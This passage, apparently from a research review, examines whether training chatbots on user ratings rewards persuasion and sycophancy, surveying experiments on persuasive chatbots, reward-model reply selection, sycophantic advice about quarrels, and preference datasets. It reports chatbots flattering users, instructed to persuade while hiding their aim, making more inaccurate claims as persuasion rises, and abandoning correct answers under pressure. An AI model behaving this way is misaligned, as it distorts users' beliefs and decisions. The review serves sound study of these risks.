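Attitude change need not be harmful, because people should update their views when they learn something relevant. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared conversations with language models to deliberative polls, in which citizens give their opinions before and after studying and discussing an issue. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average and shifted beliefs in much the same way as the polls had. About 44% of participants said that the conversation had changed their views. The polls had the further benefit of narrowing the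 gap between supporters of different parties, but there was no evidence that the chatbots did this.

### Factual claims and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their chatbots different instructions to find out what makes them persuasive. A chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's views by 8.3 points, while one told to present facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Chatbots told to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to listen at length before arguing, were less persuasive than the one told only to be persuasive.

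The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. Conversations were also more persuasive under the instructions that left participants feeling they had learned a lot. However, the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence may also make a chatbot sound more authoritative, so the claims themselves may not account for all of the 0.30 points.

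The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search score the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and they counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average of two professional fact-checkers' scores. The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims, both in percentage points.

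| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model chooses the replies (open Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (same models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 in place of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling GPT-4o of March 2025 to use facts, compared with other instructions | +3.5 | −16 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to invent facts, compared with telling it to use them | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 |

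The changes that clearly raised persuasion also lowered accuracy. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points. The chatbots averaged 22.5 claims per conversation in this group, compared with 5.6 overall, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

Making false claims doesn't appear to make chatbots more persuasive. Allowing them to invent facts didn't help, and when the researchers compared conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a chatbot pushed to produce many facts runs out of good ones. More persuasive models can also be more accurate. Among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were better on both measures.

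Readers can see at once that a reply makes many factual claims, but checking them takes work. If users are more likely to approve of replies that seem informative, their ratings could train a chatbot to make more claims, whether or not those claims are true. Training would then need a separate signal for accuracy to correct this.

### Choosing replies by predicted belief change

The part of the study closest to training on user ratings is the reward model that predicted belief change. Hackenburg and colleagues built and used it as follows:

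1. They took 56,283 conversations from their first study.
2. They cut each conversation into partial ones, ending after the first turn, the second turn and so on. A seven-turn conversation thus gave seven training examples.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be.
4. In later studies, a chatbot wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies each time a participant sent a message. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring reply.

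In the third step, the researchers also had the model predict whether the participant had given the latest message a thumbs-up, which in this experiment meant that she found it particularly compelling. The model also predicted her next message and her ratings of the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy. These extra predictions were meant to stop it from fitting the training data too closely.

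The researchers used thumbs-ups to help train a persuasive system, but only as a supporting task. They did not test a reward model trained on thumbs-ups alone. Their button was for marking compelling messages, a narrower use than on a commercial chatbot, where people also press thumbs-up for working code.

Choosing the reply predicted to work best on the participant increased the persuasive effect of two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3, or nearly a third. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Fine-tuning the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect on persuasion.

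The gain was much smaller for the leading commercial models, at about 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8. The second study, with 12 candidates per turn, found no gain (−0.08), and the third, with 20 candidates, found a gain of 0.80. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variation to select from.

Some simple statistics show why uniformity matters. Suppose that the possible replies to a message differ in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of *s*, and that the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with their true persuasiveness. If both follow a bell curve, the expected gain from sending the highest-scoring reply is:

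- with 12 candidates, about 1.63 × ρ × *s*
- with 20 candidates, about 1.87 × ρ × *s*

Going from 12 candidates to 20 adds only about 15% to the gain, whereas halving the spread between replies halves it.

The same formula applies if a company chooses replies by predicted approval, with ρ now the correlation between predicted approval and persuasiveness. If ρ were 0.6 for the belief-change model and 0.3 for the approval model, selecting for approval would produce half as much extra persuasion, even though nobody had aimed for any. If ρ were zero, it would produce none. If users dislike being swayed, ρ would be negative and selecting for approval would make the chatbot less persuasive. The experiment shows that a reward model can increase influence when influence is its target, but it doesn't establish the value of ρ for approval, on which premise 5 depends.

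Choosing among replies is also a weaker method than reinforcement learning. The reward model can only pick from what the chatbot writes, whereas repeated rounds of training could change the chatbot's behavior further. Hackenburg and colleagues think their figures are probably a lower bound for another reason. All the candidates for a given reply followed the same persuasion strategy, and there would have been more variety to choose from if the strategies had differed.

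OpenAI's own training made a larger difference than this selection did. The researchers tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. They believed the two were the same size and differed only in their training after pre-training. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive. When the researchers had not told the chatbot to use facts, the gap was 3.3 points, and the later version made about 6.5 more checkable claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 1.9 points of the gap. Participants also reported learning more from the later version, although a smaller share of its claims was accurate.

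The cause of this difference is unknown. OpenAI could have changed the example conversations, the reward signals, the length of answers or several of these at once, and Hackenburg and colleagues could not inspect the process. Their data do not connect the change to user ratings. The comparison shows that a developer's ordinary training can alter a chatbot's persuasiveness more than a deliberate attempt to raise it, and that detecting such a change requires measuring persuasion.

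### Chatbots with no instruction to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasive chatbots had a position to defend, which commercial chatbots ordinarily don't, and were told not to reveal their aim. Evidence from chatbots without such instructions is therefore more relevant to premise 4, but there is less of it.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment with spoken conversations. Participants gave their opinion on an 11-point scale from "not far enough" to "too far". A chatbot arguing for "not far enough" moved people 0.96 points towards that view, and one arguing for "too far" moved them 0.38 points the other way. Opinions also shifted, relative to the control group, when the chatbot had no instruction to take a side.

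In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose products with the help of one of five leading models, and some of the products were sponsored. A conversation alone did not significantly increase the share of people who picked a sponsored product, but telling the model to persuade them increased it sharply. More than half picked one even after the researchers warned them that the chatbot would promote certain products. The share was 40.7% when the model was told to hide its intent, perhaps because a chatbot that must be subtle can't push as hard.

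These two findings are compatible. Nothing led the chatbot without instructions to favour the sponsored products, so any influence it had would not show up as extra sales. On a political question, even a chatbot that takes no side can move opinion through the considerations it mentions. Premise 4 is well supported for chatbots instructed to persuade and has some support for chatbots without such instructions, though the size of the effect for the latter is uncertain and probably varies with the subject.

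### From paid participants to ordinary users

The effects may be weaker in ordinary use, partly because the participants were paid to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot. However, their participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, and they continued for an average of seven. The doubt also matters less for user ratings than for political campaigns. A campaign has to attract people who would rather do something else, whereas a user who rates a reply has already started a conversation about something she cares about.

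The user's existing opinions could weaken the effect more, since she chose the subject and may have firm views on it. If she already agrees with the chatbot, she also has less room to move, since a person at 90 out of 100 can rise by at most 10. Hackenburg and colleagues told their chatbots to strengthen the agreement of people who already agreed, but the average shift was 15.2 points among those who disagreed and 9.4 overall, which implies that everyone else moved less.

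Many experiments test whether chatbots can move people away from views they already hold. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 argue against each participant's own view of the minimum wage or immigration. Such experiments can't show what happens when a chatbot confirms people's existing views. Even a small change in attitude could matter in that case if it turns a leaning into a decision.

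People are also harder to persuade when they are aware of the chatbot's aims. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. Some participants first read a warning that its training data favoured sources from the opposing party, which made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation also gave some protection. A person who asks a chatbot for advice usually gets no such warning and has no reason to suspect a motive. Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots also concealed their purpose, so their participants were much like ordinary users in this respect.

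Repeated use could make the effect stronger than in any single conversation, because a person may return to the same subject for weeks and each conversation can build on what she accepted in the last. But the effect might also level off, or she might learn to discount the chatbot's advice. Experiments with one or two short conversations can't show which happens.

A commercial chatbot may also remember a lot about the user. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases also the participant's age, education and politics. This added only 0.43 points on average. The advantage could be larger in practice, because months of private conversations contain more useful material than a short questionnaire, but the result gives little support to the idea that personal details are the main source of a chatbot's influence.

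People may be easier to persuade on private subjects than on political ones. A participant who hears a surprising claim about high-speed rail can weigh it against newspapers, friends and party loyalties, but a user who describes a quarrel with her sister has no such outside check. The experiments above mostly concern public policy, so they provide little evidence of how far a chatbot can change someone's view of her own conduct.

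Persuasion experiments also differ from ratings in that they measure what people think, while a rating is something people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared effects on attitudes and on behaviour, such as signing a petition, across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation. The two effects were uncorrelated. Conversations changed attitudes more when people felt they had learned a lot from them (a correlation of 0.87), but in a second study this feeling did not predict changes in behaviour (−0.16). Telling the chatbot to use information was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get people to act. Pressing a thumbs-up takes far less commitment than signing a petition, so the same gap may not appear in ratings. Still, the replies that change attitudes most may not be the ones that get the most thumbs-ups.

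Users' approval might not reflect a chatbot's influence at all. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants talked with a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgments and with a control chatbot. They rated how much they liked each one and how convincing they found it on nine-point scales, and neither rating differed significantly between the two. A study of 53 people could easily miss a modest difference. But if people do like an influential chatbot as much as a neutral one, training on their ratings would neither reward nor discourage the influence.

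## Whether people give higher ratings to chatbots that sway or affirm them

Premise 5 combines two claims: that people approve of replies that agree with them, and that they approve of replies that have changed their minds. The small experiment on moral judgments found no sign that people liked an influential chatbot better than a neutral one. Larger studies, which measured both opinions and ratings, support the first claim better than the second.

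### Two routes from influence to approval

Suppose a man has stopped speaking to his brother over an unpaid loan and asks a chatbot whether he is right. If he already thinks he is and the chatbot agrees, he may like the reply because it confirms his view. He can like it for this reason without changing his mind, though the reply may make him more certain.

If he is undecided, the chatbot may convince him that his brother took advantage of him. He then judges the reply by his new belief, so it looks perceptive to him. If he put the chance that his brother acted in bad faith at 50% before the conversation and 80% afterwards, 30 points of his confidence in the chatbot's verdict come from the reply he is rating. An annotator who had read only his first message might still say 50%.

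Training would have different results in the two cases. The confirmation route rewards a chatbot for working out what the user thinks and agreeing with it. The persuasion route would reward it for convincing the user of any conclusion, including one he had never considered.

The table gives an example of each combination of approval and belief change, counting greater certainty as a change of belief.

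| | His belief changes | His belief stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| He approves | He arrives unsure, decides that his brother exploited him, and is grateful for the insight | He arrives certain, enjoys hearing that he is right, and leaves just as certain |
| He disapproves | The chatbot points out that he never said when he wanted the money back. He accepts this and phones his brother, but resents the lecture | The chatbot urges him to forgive his brother. He finds the advice naive and ignores it |

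A thumbs rating records whether a user approved of a reply, but not whether it changed their mind. Training on approval rewards persuasion only if users who approve have usually changed their minds and users who disapprove usually haven't. A user who is persuaded but annoyed doesn't fit this pattern, and their thumbs-down would train the chatbot to avoid a reply that did them good.

### Advice about quarrels

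Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how people judged their own conduct and how they rated the chatbot. They first found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

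Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In the first two, each participant imagined having written one of four such posts and read a reply that either affirmed the poster's actions or agreed with the community. The participant then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel and answered questions on seven-point scales. One of these two experiments also varied the tone of the reply, from warm and informal to neutral and machine-like. In the other, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and the rest that an AI had, although GPT-4o had produced all the replies.

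In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They chose kinds of conflict that were relatively minor, to limit distress, and ambiguous, so that people's views could change.

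The table shows how much higher or lower the answers were, in points on the seven-point scales, when the reply was sycophantic.

| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | Live chat about a real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right participants felt they were | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
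| Likelihood of using the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who had talked with the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to make amends and rated the replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the chatbot more. In messages to the other person, 50% of participants who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

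The same replies therefore changed people's judgments and earned better ratings. But these are group averages, so they don't show whether the participants whose judgments changed most also gave the highest ratings. One result suggests that approval and influence depend partly on different things. Participants rated a reply 0.64 points higher in quality if they believed a person had written it, yet it influenced them no more than the same reply labelled as AI.

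The experiments also had no neutral chatbot because, Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. The higher ratings could therefore reflect dislike of being condemned as much as pleasure at being affirmed, especially in the live chat, where the critical chatbot was harsher than most good advisers would be. Either chatbot could also account for the difference in how right people felt. A system trained on such ratings would drift away from criticism in either case. In the imagined quarrels, the community thought the user needed to hear criticism.

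### Validation, facts and disagreement

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, separated what makes people approve of a chatbot from what changes their attitudes. They ran three experiments with 3,285 participants on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In the first, participants discussed gun control with an ordinary GPT-4o, a version told to validate their views or a version told to question them, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Everyone rated their agreement and certainty before and after.

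The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones made them less so. People preferred the validating chatbots and chose to talk with them when they could. They saw the questioning chatbots as highly biased and the validating ones as unbiased. On average, then, the questioning chatbots moved people towards the middle, and people disliked them for it.

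In the third experiment, the researchers made two versions of each type of chatbot. One presented facts about the topic, and the other only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for the change in attitudes, and validation accounted for the enjoyment. The result on attitudes fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that chatbots persuade mainly through factual claims. The experiment also suggests that training on approval would reward validation directly, but would reward one-sided facts only when they accompany validation.

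One-sided arguments probably do accompany validation in practice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that an ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. When they told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it became more flattering and the gap grew to 59 points. A chatbot that learns to please users by validating them may therefore also become more one-sided, even if the one-sidedness does little to please them.

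In a smaller experiment, approval varied between chatbot versions, but people changed their opinions about as often with each. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, two versions were sycophantic to different degrees, and the last had no special instructions. Each of 200 participants discussed stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one version.

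Participants changed their stated opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions of the chatbot. But they gave the objective version an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. For satisfaction, they gave it 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions. Participants became less confident in their own opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the version without special instructions, though this difference is less certain. They may have rated the objective version lower because it made them doubt themselves or because its tone was colder. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the instructions changed both tone and agreement.

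Naveed and Fain also ran the four versions through a test in which a simulated user repeatedly argues for a wrong answer. The objective version still had the right answer at the end 81.9% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version. Yet participants rated the strongly sycophantic version about as highly as the uninstructed one. They had discussed policy questions with it, which had no agreed answer, so they couldn't mark it down for abandoning one.

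### How much agreement people want

The clearest evidence against premise 5 comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who had 1,500 participants make decisions in 30 kinds of task, including investing, giving money away and forecasting the stock market. After reading each problem, participants said which way they were leaning. They then talked with either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, or went straight to their decision.

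The ordinary chatbot flattered people and favoured their leanings, but on average it moved their choices away from those leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made decisions more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 experts the researchers had asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further towards their leanings. It probably moved people the other way because even a flattering chatbot mentions some considerations that the user had missed.

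The more sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their leanings less. They found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less keen to use it again. So participants preferred the chatbot that changed their choices more, apparently because it told them something worth knowing. This somewhat supports the persuasion route, though in a form that few would object to, and is evidence against the idea that more affirmation always earns more approval.

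The studies made different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Participants in Cheng's, Rathje's and Naveed's studies all gave low ratings to chatbots that disputed their views. Cheng and colleagues set their sycophantic chatbot to affirm users about as often as commercial models do, so its advantage was over a critical chatbot rather than an ordinary one. Making chatbots more agreeable than usual did not increase approval in Naveed and Fain's study and reduced it in Conlon and Schwardmann's. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation users like best.

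If so, user ratings would make a critical chatbot more agreeable but might restrain a gushing one. The point at which ratings start to discourage flattery probably depends on the subject. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had money at stake in many of their decisions, so they had reason to value information over praise. A man asking about his brother won't lose any money if the chatbot flatters him, and he may never learn that the advice was bad.

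The evidence therefore supports one half of premise 5 better than the other. People rate agreement above disagreement, especially on politics and their own conduct, but no experiment here shows that being persuaded of a new belief raises approval in itself. The correlation ρ between approval and persuasiveness could be positive when a chatbot persuades people by informing or validating them, and negative when it persuades by contradicting them.

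### Thumbs ratings in real conversations

Participants in experiments rate a chatbot because researchers ask them to. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined ratings that people had chosen to leave on Claude. The team of four, two of them from Anthropic, looked for conversations with the potential to distort one of three things:

- beliefs, as when Claude confirms a user's suspicion that strangers are following her
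- value judgments, as when a user lets Claude decide whether her partner is a bad person
- actions, as when a user sends her family a message exactly as Claude wrote it

They called this potential because a transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values or what she did next.

The researchers began with 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One model filtered out those irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest on a four-level scale, from none to severe, for each kind of distortion. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test with only four levels. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least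 a moderate potential for distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Claude rarely invented false information in the conversations that put users' beliefs at risk. More often, the user raised a suspicion, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. Claude can thus win approval in a single conversation by first affirming the user and then swaying her. When Claude agrees with something she half believes, she becomes more certain of it, and Claude's next reply seems even more perceptive to her.

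Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the overall average.

They then looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. Approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but it was well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgment that wasn't really theirs. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then written that they regretted it immediately.

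The contrast is plausible, since a person with a false belief doesn't know that it is false, whereas someone whose message ended a relationship has seen the result. But the way the researchers identified these cases exaggerates it. They recognised bad actions partly from expressions of regret, and a user who has just told Claude that she regrets following its advice is unlikely to press thumbs-up. They recognised adopted beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which express approval. Neither group includes people who changed their minds without saying so, or who regretted an action and never returned to the conversation.

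*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) offers experimental evidence that approval in the moment can be a poor guide to later benefit. Its five studies had 3,075 participants, some of whom discussed personal dilemmas with chatbots over three weeks. Sycophantic chatbots consistently made people feel good at the time, which is all that a thumbs-up given straight after a conversation would record. But the studies found no increase in intellectual humility or in connection with the people in participants' lives, benefits that such support typically brings when it comes from other people.

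The Claude ratings also didn't come from an experiment that randomly assigned users to distorting or non-distorting replies. People who seek validation may give more thumbs-ups whatever Claude writes, and people who rate replies at all are probably unusual. The average also includes conversations about code, where users can be quick to give a thumbs-down when a program fails. But Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every subject area, so the mix of subjects can't be the whole explanation.

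The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Suppose 70% of all ratings are thumbs-ups, but when people complain about their partners, replies that take their side get 80% and replies that ask how the partner sees it would have got 85%. Siding with the user then looks popular compared with the overall average, but a reward model with enough examples of both kinds of reply would learn to score the question higher. If the question would have got only 60%, the model would learn to score it lower. The Claude data fit either case, but they show that users at risk of distortion don't, on the whole, object to it through their ratings.

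### A standard reward model

Sharma and colleagues tested how a reward model of the kind used to train Claude chooses among replies to the same prompt. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 3,600 conversations that would invite a distorting reply, and kept the 360 that drew such replies most often. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 32 replies to each. The reward model selected the reply it scored highest from samples of different sizes, and Opus judged whether that reply supported distortion.

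The researchers compared it with two artificial scorers, one that always picked a distorting reply if there was one and another that always avoided them. A simple case shows how these set the limits. If 30% of possible replies are distorting and the scorer chooses from four, then the chosen reply is distorting:

- 76% of the time if the scorer always favours distortion (1 − 0.7⁴)
- 30% of the time if it is indifferent
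- 0.8% of the time if it always avoids distortion (0.3⁴)

The standard reward model's results were roughly like the indifferent scorer's. Choosing from more replies did not change the rate of distortion much. The prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the result may not hold for ordinary conversations.

Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so the result does not show what a model trained only on thumbs-ups would favour. It still matters for a developer who adds user ratings to other signals. A reward model that scores distorted and undistorted replies about equally does not change the existing rate of distortion, but it also does not offset a signal that favours distortion. Even a small weight on approval could then decide which reply scores higher, as with the two restaurant replies whose correctness scores were nearly equal.

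### Users who notice flattery

People can recognise sycophancy when asked to look for it. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than others. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would exceed one of a less sycophantic chatbot about 95% of the time. The gap was much larger for uncritical agreement (2.17) than for excitement (0.46), so people weren't reacting only to an excited tone.

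People seem less likely to object to a chatbot's influence when it agrees with them. Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the validating chatbots were unbiased. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, people called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as others described the critical one that way. A person can see that a chatbot always agrees with her and still conclude that it agrees because she is right.

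Outside experiments, some users have learned to spot flattery. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. One user had deliberately proposed bad business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others compared its answers with those of rival chatbots, asked the same question in different ways or pretended to be someone else. Many recognised flattery by the stock praise at the start of a reply.

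About 9% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy. That figure doesn't measure how common such concern is among all users, because the researchers searched for posts with words related to sycophancy. Most of the ways to detect sycophancy also require effort or outside knowledge. A founder can test a chatbot with an idea she knows is bad, but a man who doesn't know whether he wronged his brother has no such test.

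Users who dislike flattery may not do much to correct the ratings either. Some of those in Noshin and colleagues' study wrote custom instructions to make ChatGPT more critical. If the instructions work, these users see fewer flattering replies to mark down. Users who move to a rival chatbot stop rating ChatGPT's replies altogether. If many critics do either, a larger share of the remaining ratings will come from people who like the flattery or haven't noticed it.

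Other users recognise the affirmation and want it. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, poor mental health or isolation often sought it for emotional support. When they give a thumbs-up, they may be judging fairly that the reply gave them what they needed. But that rating would also train the chatbot's replies to people who had asked for an honest opinion.

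## How far human ratings account for sycophancy

Even if users prefer replies that affirm them, premise 6 faces two objections. First, paid annotators may prefer such replies just as much, in which case a company would gain little by relying on annotators instead. Second, chatbots may already be sycophantic before they are trained on anyone's preferences, in which case the sycophancy attributed to ratings would come from earlier data. Anthropic's ratings of Claude conversations can't be used to test either objection, because they don't include annotators' judgments of the same replies or cover earlier versions of the model.

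### Agreement and unwarranted agreement

The idea that human raters teach chatbots to flatter owes much to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in all five AI assistants it tested. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the 2023 team then looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, a dataset of choices that Anthropic's crowdworkers had made between pairs of replies. The team labelled each reply's features and estimated how each one affected the reply's chance of being chosen. People tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. Some forms of sycophancy also increased when the team optimised Claude 2 more strongly against a reward model.

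But a user's belief may be true, and then a reply that matches it is simply right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who did their work at Meta, built a grader to tell the two cases apart. It is a language model with detailed instructions and worked examples, and it goes through four steps:

1. It lists the user's claims and labels each one as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, unverifiable, or a matter of religion or values.
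2. It estimates how open the user is to correction and how much harm a wrong response could do.
3. It places the reply on a seven-step scale of agreeability, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6).
4. It flags inappropriate agreement if the reply fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting, and inappropriate pushback if the reply challenges a claim that was sound.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user plans to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency. The chatbot raises a concern, and the user answers that he has done his research and only wants help finding a good interest rate. A reply that praises his preparation and lists lenders counts as inappropriate agreement, because the chatbot has dropped its concern without receiving any new information.

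The grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 replies. In all 24 of its errors, it flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority saw none, so its overall rates are probably too high. This matters less for comparisons between preferred and rejected replies, because the grader applies the same standard to both.

### Crowdworkers, website visitors and annotators

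Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website chose between two replies, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, a project on how people's values differ, annotators in five countries chose the best of four replies. The researchers kept only conversations in which the user made at least one claim, and split each four-way choice into pairs.

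Each gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last two rows give the same difference for inappropriate agreement and inappropriate pushback.

| | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (visitors) | Community Alignment (annotators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Preferred reply more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
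| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Gap in inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Gap in inappropriate pushback | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

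Overall, Chatbot Arena's visitors did not reward agreement more than HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did. The average difference in agreeableness between preferred and rejected replies was slightly smaller in Chatbot Arena, but only because of pairs whose replies were equally agreeable. Among the other pairs, people chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in both datasets, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Two other grader models often rated individual pairs differently from the main one, but they also gave preferred replies higher average scores for agreeableness in every dataset.

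Much of this preference was reasonable. The gap was positive in all three datasets when users made valid factual claims, which a model should agree with. Arena visitors penalised inappropriate pushback about twice as strongly as they rewarded inappropriate agreement. Training on their votes would therefore, among other things, discourage a model from contradicting people who are right.

The groups differed most on moral and interpersonal claims that were wrong. Arena visitors favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 for the crowdworkers, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. We would expect this pattern if rating a reply to one's own question resembles taking part in a persuasion experiment. But the researchers reported results for any group of more than 100 pairs, so these samples may be small. With only 100 pairs, a gap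 this size could be off by about 15 points in either direction.

As the potential harm from wrongly agreeing rose from low to high, the Arena gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points, while the crowdworkers' gap shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. Perhaps people want reassurance about a risky plan of their own, whereas a crowdworker playing the part of the user may find it easier to prefer a warning. Yet Arena visitors preferred the less agreeable reply by 3.5 points when they seemed open to correction and their claim was invalid.

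Annotators in the American part of Community Alignment also favoured the more agreeable reply, by 10.1 points, when the user had made an invalid factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think each project's design influences what people reward. An Arena visitor may vote for the reply she likes, while a project about values may encourage annotators to consider what a reply should do.

This comparison is the closest to a direct test of whether users reward agreement more than annotators do, because one grader assessed the choices of all three groups. Arena visitors also fit much of the description in premises 1 and 2, since they receive no training and judge replies to their own prompts. But the datasets differed in their requests, replies and models as well as their raters. In the Arena, the more agreeable reply may also have come from the better model, and visitors may have voted for its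 other qualities.

An Arena vote also differs from a thumbs-up in ordinary use. The voter is on a site for comparing models, and she sees a rival reply that may contradict the one she likes. Her vote doesn't capture how a conversation affects a user's mood or whether the user decides to rate at all, both of which affect thumbs-ups. Arena votes could therefore understate how strongly thumbs-ups reward agreement, or overstate it if people seldom bother to reward a chatbot for agreeing with them.

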